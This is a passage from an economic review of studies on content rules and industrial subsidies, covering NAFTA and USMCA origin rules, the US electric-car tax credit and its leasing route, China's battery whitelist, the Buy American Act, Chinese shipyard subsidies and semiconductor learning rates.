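The estimate of a is −0.161. The average restricted input had a log rule count of 3.004, so the rules lowered the growth of outside imports relative to NAFTA imports by 0.161 × 3.004 ≈ 0.48 in logarithms. Outside imports were therefore about 38 per cent lower, compared with those from the United States and Canada, than they would have been without the rules. The study's headline figure of 45 per cent is the same effect expressed as a share of the actual change in imports. For the average product and country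 of origin, outside imports still more than tripled over the period, but they would have grown faster without the rules.

Only the strict rules had any effect. The estimates for irrelevant and flexible rules are close to zero. The result for irrelevant rules is reassuring, because a measurable effect there would have meant that the comparison was picking up something else. The result for flexible rules is harder to interpret, because the data link each rule to the inputs it names and would miss a firm that met the percentage test by buying some other part in North America. It shows that manufacturers avoid buying a named input in North America when the rule lets them, but not that percentage rules have no effect on where firms buy.

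Lobbying could have distorted the comparison if Mexican producers had obtained strict rules for the inputs where foreign competition was growing fastest. To limit this risk, the comparison uses Mexico, which inherited about 90 per cent of NAFTA's rules from a 1988 agreement between the United States and Canada. The results also hold when the 1988 rules are used in place of NAFTA's. It is harder to rule out that Asian suppliers happened to improve most in products with few strict rules, such as electronics, in which case the estimate would overstate the rules' effect.

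The study is also least informative about electronics. The average textile input faced 277 strict rules, while the average input in machinery and electrical goods faced fewer than five, partly because IBM had pushed for lenient rules on computers. Mexican imports of machinery and electrical goods from outside NAFTA rose 18-fold between 1991 and 2003, from $1.2 billion to $22 billion, while those from NAFTA partners rose less than sixfold. American computer firms depended on Asian parts and said so, and the negotiators agreed to lenient rules. Chip designers today have at least as strong a reason to ask for the same treatment.

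The study shows that the rule diverted trade. Mexican factories bought from American and Canadian suppliers when they would otherwise have bought from elsewhere, presumably paying more or accepting a worse fit, though the study has no data on the cost. It covers only imports, so it does not show whether Mexican suppliers also gained. Nor does it show whether Asian and European firms moved plants into North America to keep their customers. Conconi and colleagues leave both questions for future work. The method also deliberately removes the effect that worried Grossman, the fall in demand for all parts when the final product becomes more expensive.

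### The electric-car credit and the way around it

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered buyers of electric cars an income tax credit of up to $7,500, with content conditions that took effect in stages over eight months. Researchers could therefore compare several groups of cars that lost or gained the credit on known dates.

| From | What a buyer needed for the credit |
|---|---|
| 17 August 2022 | Final assembly in North America |
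| 1 January 2023 | Also a list price below $55,000 for cars or $80,000 for SUVs and trucks, and an income below a limit ($300,000 for a married couple) |
| 18 April 2023 | $3,750 if at least 40 per cent of the battery minerals came from the United States or a free-trade partner, or from recycling in North America; another $3,750 if at least 50 per cent of the battery components came from North America |

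The required percentages were due to rise each year. In May 2023, only 10 of the 49 electric models on sale met the conditions for the full credit, according to Fortune (2023).

A separate part of the same law gave businesses a $7,500 credit for electric vehicles, with no conditions on origin, price or income. In late December 2022 the Treasury announced that a leasing company could claim this credit for a car it leased to a private customer. From January 2023, anyone who wanted a German or Korean electric car could lease it and let the leasing company collect the credit. The choice between complying with the content rule and paying the penalty depends on the size of the penalty, which was now zero for customers willing to lease.

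Allcott, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of "Buy American"*, tracked monthly registrations and prices through 2022 and 2023, using petrol cars as the comparison. After the leasing route opened, the share of customers who leased rose by 40 to 45 percentage points among the European and Asian models that had lost the credit in August 2022, and by 20 to 30 points among most other electric cars. The price of leasing fell by $5,000 or more relative to buying, so customers got most of the $7,500. Allcott and colleagues attribute 85 per cent of the overall shift to the content conditions and the rest to the income limits. Some dealers suggested leasing a car and immediately buying it out, but few customers seem to have done so, based on Texas registration records.

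Purchase prices changed only modestly when a model lost the credit. Taken at face value, this means buyers had been getting most of the credit's value and carmakers did not cut prices to make up for its loss. But a severe shortage of chips and other parts was also affecting car prices in those months, so the study presents this result with caution.

The conditions barely changed where carmakers built their cars. Most of the models that lost the credit stayed in the same plants, and the United States assembled about 70 per cent of the electric cars sold there both at the start of 2022 and at the end of 2023. Foreign makers were launching many new models in those years, so the share might have fallen without the law. Volkswagen moved production of one model from Germany to Tennessee, but it had begun the move before the law passed, and Hyundai had already announced its Georgia plant by then.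 Changing battery suppliers takes longer than the period the data cover.

The credit did change which cars people chose. Allcott and colleagues estimated this with a model of the car market in which customers choose which car to get and whether to buy or lease it, and carmakers set prices in response. In the model, removing all electric-car credits raises foreign firms' share of electric-car sales by a third and reduces total electric-car sales by a fifth. It also eliminates 12,000 to 15,000 of the roughly 850,000 jobs in the American car industry, which means the credits cost at least $169,000 per job. The extra cars assembled in the United States because of the credits would use the capacity of one large plant, possibly two.

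The policy's estimated benefit depends on the alternative. Each dollar of government spending brought Americans benefits worth $1.11 compared with having no credits, and $1.96 compared with the credits that existed before 2022. The older scheme limited how many cars per manufacturer could qualify, and Tesla and General Motors had already reached the limit, so it mostly subsidised foreign brands. Much of the gain in the second comparison comes from moving profits from foreign carmakers to American ones, and the calculation leaves out any retaliation by foreign governments. Allcott and colleagues had published similar estimates of $1.10 and $1.92 in 2024.

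Between 72 and 84 per cent of the people who claimed a credit would have chosen an electric car anyway, so each additional electric car cost the government $26,500 to $36,500.

Leasing had the lowest return, between 45 and 68 cents per dollar. Leased cars could get the credit without meeting the content rule, and many people who leased a foreign car to get it would otherwise have bought an American electric car, or the same foreign one without a subsidy. Closing this route would have saved money. By the study's estimates, dropping the content conditions on purchases would have made Americans better off if they counted the worldwide damage from carbon emissions, but worse off if they counted only the damage at home.

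The model assumes that the cars on sale, their production costs and the plant locations stay fixed. That is reasonable for 2022 and 2023, but it excludes the outcomes the law's supporters cared most about, such as new battery plants, new suppliers and lower costs as manufacturers gain experience. Congress ended the credits in September 2025, seven years ahead of schedule, so carmakers never had the decade of demand the law had promised. Simulations of subsidies tied to battery content let carmakers switch suppliers, but their results depend on assumptions about how easily carmakers can do so.

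## Estimated models of cars, batteries and government purchasing

Comparing purchases with and without a content rule can show what the rule costs, but it rarely shows whether the rule changes where firms build factories. Firms need years to plan and open a plant, and a rule that lasts that long usually covers the whole market, leaving no purchases outside the rule for comparison. Economists therefore build estimated models. They write equations for the choices firms and buyers make, fit them to data, and solve them again with the policy changed or removed.

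### Fitting a model and running it again

Car parts make a simple example, which comes from Head, Mayer and Melitz (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements*. A carmaker needs a very large number of parts and can buy each one inside North America or outside it. The two costs vary at random from part to part, and the carmaker takes the cheaper. Its choices then depend on two numbers: d, the average cost of a foreign part relative to a regional one, and k, which is higher when costs vary less between parts. With no content rule,

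regional share of parts = 1 ÷ (1 + d^−k)

Economists can't observe d directly, but regional shares are recorded, so they solve the equation for d. If k is 4 and a car has 61 per cent regional parts without pressure from a rule, d must be about 1.12. That means foreign parts cost 12 per cent more on average, largely because heavy parts are expensive to ship. In practice, economists do this for a whole industry at once. They guess the average and spread of d, simulate car lines (a car line is a model built at a particular plant), work out whether each would meet the rule then in force, and compare the resulting range of regional shares with the real one. They repeat this for a large grid of guesses and keep the one that fits best.

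Then they change the rule and solve for the new choices. If a rule requires a share r of the parts to be regional,

cost of parts = r^(1 + 1/k) + d × (1 − r)^(1 + 1/k)

With d at 1.12 and k at 4, which is about the median North American car line, a 75 per cent rule raises the cost of parts by 1.3 per cent compared with no rule, an 85 per cent rule by 4.1 per cent and a 100 per cent rule by 13 per cent. If the penalty for ignoring the rule is 2.5 per cent of the cost of parts, the carmaker complies with rules of up to about 80 per cent. If the penalty is 25 per cent, it complies with any rule.

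The model estimated that 92 per cent of US-made cars entering Canada in 2019 met the rule, close to the 97 per cent in the customs data, which it was not fitted to match. This tests the model only at the old requirement. A model can also predict only the responses its equations allow, so one that fixes plant locations will never show a plant moving, however strict the rule.

### The North American car rule

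Head, Mayer and Melitz (2024), in *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin*, applied this method to the increase in the North American content requirement for cars from 62.5 to 75 per cent, which the USMCA phased in from 2020. They took the regional shares from the labels that American law requires on every new car, which give the share of its parts, by cost, that comes from the United States and Canada. They derived the penalties from industry records of where each car line sells its cars.

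The penalty for missing the rule varies much more than the tariff, because a carmaker owes duty only on cars that cross a border. In 2018 Ford sold 76,000 American-made Mustangs in the United States and only about 9,500 in Canada and Mexico, so it would owe duty on very few of them. Its Fiesta plant in Mexico sent about 53,000 of its 66,000 cars to the United States and Canada, so it would owe duty on most of them. The American tariff is also higher on light trucks, at 25 per cent, than on cars, at 2.5 per cent. Averaged over all sales of each model, the penalty was 23 per cent on a Mexican-made Chevrolet Silverado and 3 per cent on a Mexican-made Volkswagen Golf.

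In the 2023 study, Head and colleagues kept every assembly plant where it was and sorted the car lines by how they would respond:

| Position under the 62.5% rule | Response to the 75% rule | Share of car lines | Change in parts jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just met it | Gives up and pays the tariff | 17% | −11.9% |
| Exceeded it by choice | Gives up and pays the tariff | 7% | −0.4% |
| Just met it | Raises regional content to 75% | 7% | +15.5% |
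| Exceeded it by choice | Raises regional content to 75% | 35% | +8.0% |
| Exceeded it by choice | Already above 75% | 26% | +0.7% |
| Did not meet it | Still does not | 8% | +0.7% |
| All car lines | | 100% | +2.3% |

About two fifths of the car lines raised their regional parts as the negotiators wanted, but about a quarter stopped complying, which cancelled most of the gain. If every car line had raised its regional parts in proportion to the requirement, parts jobs would have risen by 20 per cent. The chief lobbyist for Canadian parts makers had predicted 25 per cent more volume. Car prices rose by about 0.3 per cent.

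American negotiators had first asked for 85 per cent. In the model, raising the requirement from 75 to 85 per cent makes another third of car lines stop complying and cuts parts jobs by 0.6 per cent. Raising it from 75 to 100 per cent cuts them by 4.7 per cent, because fewer than one car line in twenty still complies. In the same model, the 62.5 per cent rule increases parts jobs by 2 per cent compared with no rule, so a 100 per cent rule would leave North America with slightly fewer parts jobs than it would have with no rule.

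*The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2022), an early draft of the 2024 study, estimated that the 75 per cent rule raised employment by 1.2 per cent. The published version counts assembly jobs as well as parts jobs and treats cars and trucks separately, and its estimates are less favourable. It finds that, even with assembly plants fixed, the rule reduces employment on cars in all three countries, because the tariff is too low to make compliance worthwhile for enough car lines. On trucks, where the tariff is ten times higher, employment rises in Canada and Mexico.

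The result gets worse once carmakers can move assembly. A car built in Mexico for an American buyer owes the tariff if it doesn't meet the rule, but the same car built in Tennessee does not, so a stricter rule pulls some assembly into the United States. It also pushes some out of North America, because a carmaker that has given up on meeting the rule has less reason to build there. Canada and Mexico lose more jobs than the United States gains, and employment across the region falls by about half a per cent for both cars and trucks.

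Plants that leave the region do so much damage because their parts orders go with them. Melitz reported in a 2025 conference talk, *Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production*, that when General Motors and Ford assemble cars in the region, they buy 71 per cent of the parts there, compared with 12 per cent for cars they assemble elsewhere. The figures are 60 and 4 per cent for Japanese carmakers, and 46 and 3 per cent for German ones.

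The study's weakest assumption is that parts makers do not build new plants in response to the rule. A carmaker in the model can buy a North American transmission at a given cost, but suppliers cannot lower that cost by opening new plants, as the rule's supporters hoped they would. Head and colleagues acknowledge this, and answer that letting assemblers move as well makes the employment effects worse. They also leave out the USMCA's requirement that 40 to 45 per cent of a car's content come from workers earning at least $16 an hour, which affects Mexico most, where they put factory wages at about $4. Both omissions affect the size of the estimate. I trust its direction more for cars than for trucks, because trade records after 2020 show importers paying the tariff on more Mexican cars.

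### Subsidies tied to local batteries

*Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the missing factor, the cost of building a plant. An electric car assembly plant costs $660 million on average and a battery plant $1.85 billion, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Industrial Policies Shaped the Global Electric Vehicle Supply Chain* (2026). Because plants cost this much, a carmaker opens few of them and serves many markets from each, so whether one site is worth opening depends on all the others.

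That makes the problem hard to solve, because ten possible sites for cell plants and ten for assembly plants give a firm 2^20, or about a million, combinations of open and closed plants. The study instead compares routes from a cell plant through an assembly plant to the buyer. Each model has only 100 such routes in each market, and a standard optimisation method finds the best set of routes and plants together.

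The data trace electric cars from battery cell to assembly plant to buyer in 24 large markets from 2015 to 2023. Fewer than 5 per cent of cells or cars of a given specification come from more than one supplier, which supports the assumption that a firm picks the cheapest source. The researchers estimated production and plant costs by finding the values that made the simulated choices resemble the real ones.

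Using those costs, they simulated three versions of a 20 per cent subsidy for buyers. With no conditions, North American spending on electric cars rises by 86 per cent. If only cars assembled in the region qualify, it rises by 71 per cent, and if the cells must be local too, by 32 per cent. Even the unconditional subsidy increases assembly lines by 16 per cent and cell lines by 7 per cent, because higher sales spread the cost of a plant over more cars. With the full local requirement, cell lines increase by 27 per cent.

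The cost of the average delivered car rises by only about 2 per cent under the full requirement, which is far too little to explain a drop from 86 to 32. Most of the difference must come from cars that never get the subsidy. A carmaker might give up the 20 per cent subsidy because, on a rough calculation, switching from Asian to North American cells would add about 22 per cent to the cost of the car, before any saving on shipping. European cells cost 39 per cent less to make than North American ones and 6 per cent more than Asian ones, so North American cells cost about 74 per cent more than Asian ones (1.06 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.74). Cells are 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a battery, and batteries are around 40 per cent of the cost of an electric car.

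The same calculation for Europe gives less than 2 per cent, so its trade-off is milder. An unconditional subsidy raises European spending on electric cars by 63 per cent, and one that requires the full supply chain to be in Europe raises it by about 31 per cent. With that requirement, Europe keeps about half of the increase, while North America keeps 37 per cent of its increase.

A subsidy that requires only local assembly can make cars cheaper to deliver. Suppose importing adds $1,500 to the cost of each car and a firm expects to sell 300,000 cars in the region over the life of a plant. A local plant would save $450 million but cost $660 million, so the firm imports. A subsidy reserved for locally assembled cars can make the plant worth building, and once it is open, each car costs $1,500 less to deliver. Head and colleagues show that this is possible in theory, though the assembly requirement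 still reduced sales in North America.

Ko, an economist at the University of Colorado Boulder, finds a similar main trade-off in a separate model of the Inflation Reduction Act, in which battery output and jobs rise but sales of electric cars fall. Looser thresholds bring larger gains in jobs and foreign investment but a bigger fall in sales, presumably because more carmakers find it worthwhile to switch to the more expensive cells.

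The assumptions that make the plant-location model solvable are also its weak points. Melitz lists three: the cost of one more unit never changes, plants have no capacity limit, and carmakers and suppliers don't bargain, as if a single firm made every decision. The third is the least realistic. *Industrial policies for multi-stage production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), an early draft of the same study, reported that the Chinese cell maker CATL supplied 47 carmakers in 2022 and Korea's LG supplied 15. An independent cell maker can spread the cost of a $1.85 billion plant over several customers, so a content rule might attract more plants than the model predicts. The constant-cost assumption is also doubtful for a new plant. When Tesla and Panasonic opened their battery factory in Nevada in 2017, it scrapped 80 to 90 per cent of what it made, and took years to cut that to 15 per cent.

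### China's battery whitelist

Barwick and colleagues studied learning of that kind under a Chinese content rule on batteries. From January 2016 to June 2019, an electric car qualified for China's purchase subsidy only if its battery came from a producer on a government whitelist, all of whom were Chinese. Japanese and South Korean cell makers, which were more efficient at the time, lost access to the subsidised part of the largest market.

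The data cover electric-car sales by model in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, which together made up about 95 per cent of world sales, along with the supplier of each model's battery and the subsidies on offer. Battery costs are trade secrets, so the study works them out from car prices:

battery cost = car price − carmaker's markup − cost of the rest of the car − battery maker's markup

The study infers the markups from how strongly buyers react to prices, since a firm that easily loses customers when it raises prices can't charge much above cost. This is the weakest part of the study, because an error in either markup makes the estimated battery cost wrong too. The researchers got similar results under several assumptions about how carmakers and suppliers settle on prices, and they checked their cost estimates against industry reports and trade data.

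Learning is also hard to measure because efficient firms sell more, so experience and low cost go together even if nobody learns. Barwick and colleagues used differences in subsidies to separate the effect of learning from that of efficiency. A supplier whose customers happened to sell cars in countries with generous subsidies gained experience faster for reasons unrelated to its efficiency. If its costs then fell faster too, experience was probably the cause.

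The 9.2 per cent learning rate comes from the latest version of the paper. The January 2025 version gave 7.5 per cent. To match its rival's present costs, a producer whose costs are 30 per cent higher has to multiply its cumulative output by 6.6 at the newer rate, or by about ten at the older one.

By these estimates, the whitelist helped the firms it protected. Production moved to Chinese suppliers, which gained experience and became cheaper. Chinese car buyers paid more. Chinese carmakers lost at first but gained later, once sales had concentrated in the best domestic suppliers and battery costs had fallen. Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada together lost $5.88 billion in the version with the lower learning rate.

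The researchers also modelled the whitelist as if it had applied in 2021–2024. China then loses overall, because its buyers lose more than its battery makers gain. Part of the reason is that each additional unit lowers costs by less as output grows. At a 9.2 per cent learning rate, a firm that doubles its output from one unit to two cuts a unit cost of $100 by $9.20. After seven doublings the cost is about $51, and cutting another $4.70 takes 128 more units. Market size probably matters too, since a rule that raises the price of every car costs more in total when there are more buyers. East Asian plants built about 250,000 battery-electric cars in 2015 and 5.9 million in 2022, according to the 2024 draft by Head and colleagues.

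The study also supports one condition of the infant-industry case, that a firm does not keep all the benefit of its own learning. CATL captured only 22 per cent of the total gain from its own extra experience, and the rest went to other firms and to buyers. This is an argument for supporting battery production, but not necessarily through a content rule. Ordinary consumer subsidies also speed up learning, and in the model they raised world sales of electric cars much more with learning than without it. Their drawback for a government is that some of the gains go abroad. The United States and Canada kept 49 per cent of the worldwide gains from American subsidies, while Japan and South Korea got 28 per cent. China kept about 93 per cent of the gains from its own subsidies, mainly because it imported few electric cars and its carmakers mostly bought their batteries at home.

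China also had suppliers ready to benefit from the protection. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI research centre, stresses that the rule arrived while CATL and BYD were catching up technologically. The simulation does not show what the rule would do in a country that starts without such firms.

### The Buy American Act

A content rule on government purchases can change what gets built without changing what private buyers pay. The United States has had such a rule since 1933, when the Buy American Act required federal agencies to buy goods made in the country, with at least half of their component costs spent there, unless a waiver applied. That threshold is due to reach 75 per cent by 2029, according to NBER's *Employment Effects of the Buy American Act*.

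*The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues, 2024) first uses federal contract records to measure how much the government imports. Customs officers do not record who ends up with a product, so the statisticians who compile standard international tables assume that the government imports the same share of each good as everyone else. In 84 per cent of industries, the government's import share was about a tenth of the share assumed in the tables.

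The gap between the government's import share and the private one indicates how strict the rule is. Suppose private buyers import 30 per cent of some product and the government imports 3 per cent. In a typical trade model, with a standard value of 4 for how readily buyers switch between countries, the government is behaving as if foreign goods cost about 93 per cent more than they do. Some of the gap may exist because foreign firms can find American contracting difficult regardless of the law. To separate the two causes, the study looked at what federal agencies in Europe bought from European suppliers, since the act exempts goods for use outside the United States. In the most conservative estimate, the difficulty of contracting accounts for about half of the gap and the rule for the rest.

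The researchers put these barriers into a model of the whole economy, in which workers can also choose not to work, and simulated removing them except in industries that matter for national security. This eliminated about 100,000 manufacturing jobs under the broad measure of strictness and just over 50,000 under the narrow one. Each job the rule preserves costs Americans between $111,500 and $137,700, measured as the money that would compensate them for having the rule. The total cost under the broad measure is $13 billion to $14 billion.

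The 75 per cent component rule adds 41,300 jobs at a cost of $154,000 to $237,800 each, or $6 billion to $10 billion in total. These jobs are more expensive partly because the industries that gain protection from foreign components employ fewer workers for each dollar of output. The higher component costs also fall mainly on the regions that supply the government, so the government pays more for what it buys.

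In 2014, the model's base year, the old 50 per cent threshold limited component imports in only one industry, computers and electronics, which includes chips. In other industries, government suppliers would have used enough American components even without the rule.

The study also tested whether the act works as industrial policy. If industries become more productive as they grow, the government should favour American goods most strongly in the industries where scale matters most. But the strictness of the rule has no relation to the benefits of scale. Varying its strictness across industries to match those benefits perfectly would make Americans better off by only $3.69 each and would eliminate 13,700 jobs.

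The estimates depend heavily on how one interprets the import gap. Any preference for American goods that agencies have at home and not in Europe counts as an effect of the law, which could overstate both the jobs and the total cost. The figures for the 75 per cent rule are even less certain, because no one has yet seen how suppliers respond to it. Some may stop selling to the government, which is the only legal way for a firm to avoid the rule. An earlier estimate by the economists Hufbauer and Jung, based on the aggregate tables, put the cost at more than $250,000 per job.

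### When a rule builds factories

The effect of a content rule depends heavily on the size of the penalty, and just as much on which sales the penalty covers. If assembly does not move, the same 75 per cent rule raises truck employment in Canada and Mexico but lowers car employment there. The main difference is that the tariff for breaking the rule is 25 per cent on trucks and 2.5 per cent on cars. The North American penalty applies only to vehicles that cross a border, as about a tenth of Mustangs do. Under China's whitelist, a carmaker could lose the subsidy on every electric car it sold in its largest market, so it could not avoid the penalty by selling at home.

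A large penalty does little if domestic inputs cost too much. North American cells are so expensive that a carmaker could lose money by using them to qualify for a 20 per cent subsidy, while in Europe the extra cost is small. This is awkward for governments, because a content rule costs least where domestic producers can nearly compete already. Head and colleagues find that even an unconditional subsidy adds more factories in Europe than in North America.

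Volume matters too, and a content rule tends to reduce it. In North America, the full local requirement adds 20 percentage points to the growth in cell lines compared with an unconditional subsidy, but takes 54 points off the growth in spending on electric cars. North America had nine cell plants in 2022. If the number of plants grew in proportion to lines, the 27 per cent increase under the requirement would mean two or three more plants, compared with less than one under the unconditional subsidy.

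New cell plants also do more to raise domestic capacity than to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A cell plant in Ohio needs both lithium and cobalt, and in 2022 China refined 59 per cent of the world's lithium and 75 per cent of its cobalt.

### Who pays

Buyers pay in all four cases, but they do not always notice. The North American car rule raises prices by about 0.3 per cent. Strict conditions on a subsidy cost buyers much more, in the form of a discount they do not receive. Under the Buy American Act the government is the buyer, so taxpayers pay.

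Content rules also hurt firms and workers in other countries, including allies. Japanese and Korean battery makers lost sales to the whitelist, and the stricter car rule that the United States demanded took jobs from Canada and Mexico, its partners in the agreement. The United States gains jobs from the car rule, so it may suit American negotiators even though it shrinks the region's industry.

Cost per job is a poor guide for choosing between these policies. The Buy American figures measure the loss to Americans as a whole, while Allcott and colleagues' estimate of $169,000 per job for the electric-car credits comes from a different model with a different baseline. Comparisons within a single model are fairer, and in the 2023 study by Head and colleagues each extra job costs more as the rule gets stricter. Introducing the 62.5 per cent rule raises parts jobs by 2 per cent and car prices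 by 0.1 per cent. Raising the requirement to 75 per cent adds 2.3 per cent to jobs but 0.3 per cent to prices, and raising it to 85 per cent adds another 0.4 per cent to prices and cuts jobs.

None of the four studies estimates the losses from waiting for domestic supply. The plant-location model compares one set of factories with another and leaves out the years it takes to build them. Buyers in China could get a Chinese battery from the first day of the whitelist, though at a higher price, so that case does not show the losses from going without batteries.

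## Estimated models of subsidies to shipyards and chipmakers

A government that wants factories can also subsidise them directly and let firms buy their inputs anywhere. A subsidy can support production for export, whereas a content rule works only on sales the government can control. Chinese shipowners placed fewer than 10 per cent of the world's ship orders between 2010 and 2013, and China's shipyards exported more than 80 per cent of their ships, so making Chinese shipowners buy at home would have done little for the yards. China subsidised the yards instead, and by 2009 it was the world's largest shipbuilder.

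### Finding hidden subsidies

No one outside the Chinese government knows what the policy cost, partly because trade agreements prohibit many of these subsidies and governments don't publicize them. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates the amounts from how shipyards behaved, using data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014. Barwick also co-wrote the study of China's battery whitelist.

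The subsidies came in three forms. Production subsidies, such as cheap steel and loans to ship buyers, lowered the cost of each ship. Investment subsidies, such as low-interest loans, lowered the cost of expanding a yard. Entry subsidies, such as cheap coastal land and quick licensing, lowered the cost of opening a new yard.

A yard takes orders until the cost of one more ton is close to the price, and that cost rises as the yard gets busier. The study estimates how much a yard of a given size, age and location would build at given prices for ships and steel. From 2006, Chinese yards built more than the estimated amount. The study also estimates that a 10 per cent rise in price makes yards build about 22 per cent more bulk carriers. Yards that built 22 per cent more at an unchanged price would therefore be acting as if they received a subsidy of about 10 per cent of the price.

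China's production subsidy was an estimated 14 to 18 per cent of the average ship price between 2006 and 2008, and smaller after that. Yards also invested as if the state paid 27 per cent of the cost of new equipment, rising to 46 per cent from 2009. More than 30 new yards a year opened in China during the boom, compared with one or two a year in Japan and in South Korea. That rate of entry implies that the state covered between 51 and 64 per cent of the cost of opening a yard, depending on the province.

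Subsidies from 2006 to 2013 totalled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), or about 46 per cent of the industry's revenue in those years. Entry subsidies made up 431 billion, production subsidies 156 billion and investment subsidies 37 billion.

The method counts anything that lowered Chinese yards' costs after 2006 as a subsidy, unless the model already includes it. Barwick and colleagues checked this by pooling the Chinese yards with Japanese and South Korean ones and leaving out the newest yards, and the estimated production subsidy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The entry subsidy is probably the least certain of the three, because nobody observes what it costs to open a yard and because the estimate may include quicker licensing, which costs the state very little.

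### Market share without a return

The researchers then simulated the industry without the subsidies. In the simulation, removing them cut the number of yards that opened in China between 2006 and 2013 from 143 to 64, and cut investment from 80 billion yuan to 33 billion. It also lowered China's share of the world market from 42 per cent to 29, and raised South Korea's from 39 to 48 and Japan's from 20 to 23. About 70 per cent of the output that the subsidies added in China replaced ships that South Korean and Japanese yards would have built.

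The policy achieved the government's goal for production capacity, but it was a poor investment. Over the long run, Chinese yards gained only 18 yuan in profit for every 100 yuan of subsidy.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a ship costs $107 million to build and sells for $100 million. A yard won't build it without a subsidy, but with $10 million from the state it will, and it earns $3 million. The country gains $100 million of sales and a larger share of the market, but the state has spent $10 million to create $3 million of profit. The other $7 million covers the gap between the ship's cost and its price. If enough yards do this, ship prices also fall, and the yards that were already profitable earn less.

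From 2009, bulk carriers cost 16.8 per cent less than they would have without the subsidies. Shipowners worldwide gained 290 billion yuan from lower prices, but few of them were Chinese, so counting the gains of Chinese shipowners raises the return on the subsidies only from 18 to 24 per cent.

The policy looks better when judged by sales. Each yuan of production or investment subsidy raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan when that type of subsidy was used alone. Chinese planners set output targets, and local officials' promotions often depended on meeting such targets, which may explain why these subsidies were popular.

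The wider benefits are harder to value. More ships made shipping cheaper, and the researchers roughly estimate that this raised China's trade by 5 per cent, or $144 billion a year, compared with subsidies averaging $11.3 billion. China's gain from the extra trade would be much smaller than the value of the trade itself. Deliveries of naval ships from yards that also build commercial ones rose several-fold over the period, but there is too little data to estimate how much the subsidies contributed.

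### Which yards got the money, and when

Barwick and colleagues also simulated other ways to spend the money. The table gives the extra profit of Chinese yards for every 100 yuan of subsidy.

| Simulated policy | Extra profit per 100 yuan |
|---|---|
| All three subsidies, as adopted | 18 |
| Entry subsidies only | 32 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
| Production and investment subsidies, 2006–2008 boom only | 38 |
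| Production and investment subsidies, 2009–2013 slump only | 70 |
| Production and investment subsidies from 2014, all yards | 37 |
| Production and investment subsidies from 2014, the 56 most profitable yards | 71 |

Entry subsidies do badly because they attract small, high-cost yards. Only 49 per cent of entry subsidies went to yards more efficient than the median, compared with 82 per cent of production subsidies. The three subsidies together do worse than any one alone, since entry subsidies bring in weak yards and the other two keep them open. Once the boom ended, many of these yards sat idle. Without subsidies, Chinese yards would have produced 19 per cent more for each yuan of capital between 2009 and 2013.

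Shipyard subsidies work better in a slump because they put idle docks to use and because the yards still working tend to have lower costs. In a boom, yards are nearly full and expanding is expensive. China spent 90 per cent of its shipbuilding subsidies during the boom. Governments subsidising chip plants are also spending during a boom, with the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory sold out for years, but a government worried about a cutoff cannot easily wait for a slump.

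Choosing recipients well roughly doubles the return, but the government did not choose very well. In 2013 it began listing approved yards for priority support. Of the 56 yards on its first list that the researchers could match to their data, only 31 were among the 56 most profitable. The list also favoured state-owned firms.

Time limits also raise the return. In a separate simulation with steady demand, permanent subsidies returned 47 yuan per 100 spent, temporary subsidies returned 55, and temporary subsidies limited to efficient yards returned 75. The best duration was three to five years. All of these return less than the state spends, so shipbuilding subsidies need a justification other than the industry's profits.

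Learning by doing doesn't provide that justification in shipbuilding. The researchers found no evidence that yards' costs fell with their own experience or the industry's, probably because bulk carriers and tankers are mature products. Chips are very different in this respect, so the returns on ship subsidies may understate the returns on chip subsidies.

### How much governments support chipmakers

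Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, measured chip subsidies in two ways. They first searched policy documents from 2010 to 2022, found 58 measures in 17 countries, and added up the announced spending. South Korea's total was $51 per $1,000 of GDP, and China's was $42. Both figures are rough because they count loans and share purchases at full value, though governments may recover much of that money. The Chinese figure also relies on a market research firm's estimates of provincial spending, and the firm's method is unknown.

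The second way resembles the shipbuilding method. The researchers used 17,089 survey responses from companies that design chips and pay foundries to make them. The responses covered 2004 to 2019 and about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for such companies worldwide. The researchers inferred each country's production costs from wafer prices, removed the effects of wages, quality, technology and experience, and treated any remaining cost advantage as a subsidy. By this measure, costs in every other country or region were 4 to 7 per cent below Taiwan's. The gap was 6.8 per cent for Japan, 6.6 for South Korea, 6.3 for China and 4.3 for the United States, which had the smallest.

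Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China is not an outlier for its size. Both methods support this, but neither provides strong evidence on China, and the second can't distinguish a subsidy from a lasting advantage such as cheap land or power. The survey ends before the large subsidy programmes that began around 2020.

### Learning that crosses borders

Chipmakers learn mainly by raising their yield, the share of chips that work. As much as 90 per cent of output can be defective early in a product's life, but that share later falls below 10 per cent. When yield rises from 10 to 90 per cent, a wafer with room for 60 chips gives 54 good ones instead of six, which cuts the cost of each by almost nine tenths.

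Goldberg and colleagues estimate what counts as experience for a foundry that uses a particular manufacturing process:

experience = own output on this process + 0.18 × own output on other processes + 0.14 × other countries' output on this process

A foundry's cost falls by an estimated 22.3 per cent each time total output doubles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16 to 28 per cent. This total includes the foundry's own output on the same process, its output on other processes, and foreign output. Without foreign output, the estimated learning rate, or fall in cost per doubling, is 12.4 per cent. It is 4.5 per cent if only the foundry's own output on the same process counts.

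A wafer made abroad adds about a seventh as much to a foundry's experience as one it makes itself, but many more wafers are made abroad. Suppose a new foundry has made one million wafers while the rest of the world has made 20 million. Its experience is 1 + 0.14 × 20 = 3.8 million wafers, of which 2.8 million come from foreign production. Without access to foreign learning, its cost would be about 60 per cent higher. With that access, doubling its own output raises its experience to 4.8 million and cuts its cost by about 8 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if only its own output counted.

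The researchers suspect that customers and suppliers carry knowledge between foundries. A chip designer that has solved a problem with one foundry takes the solution to the next, and ASML sells its improved machines to foundries in several countries. Licensing, foreign investment and engineers moving between foundries could have the same effect, and the researchers can't distinguish these explanations with the data.

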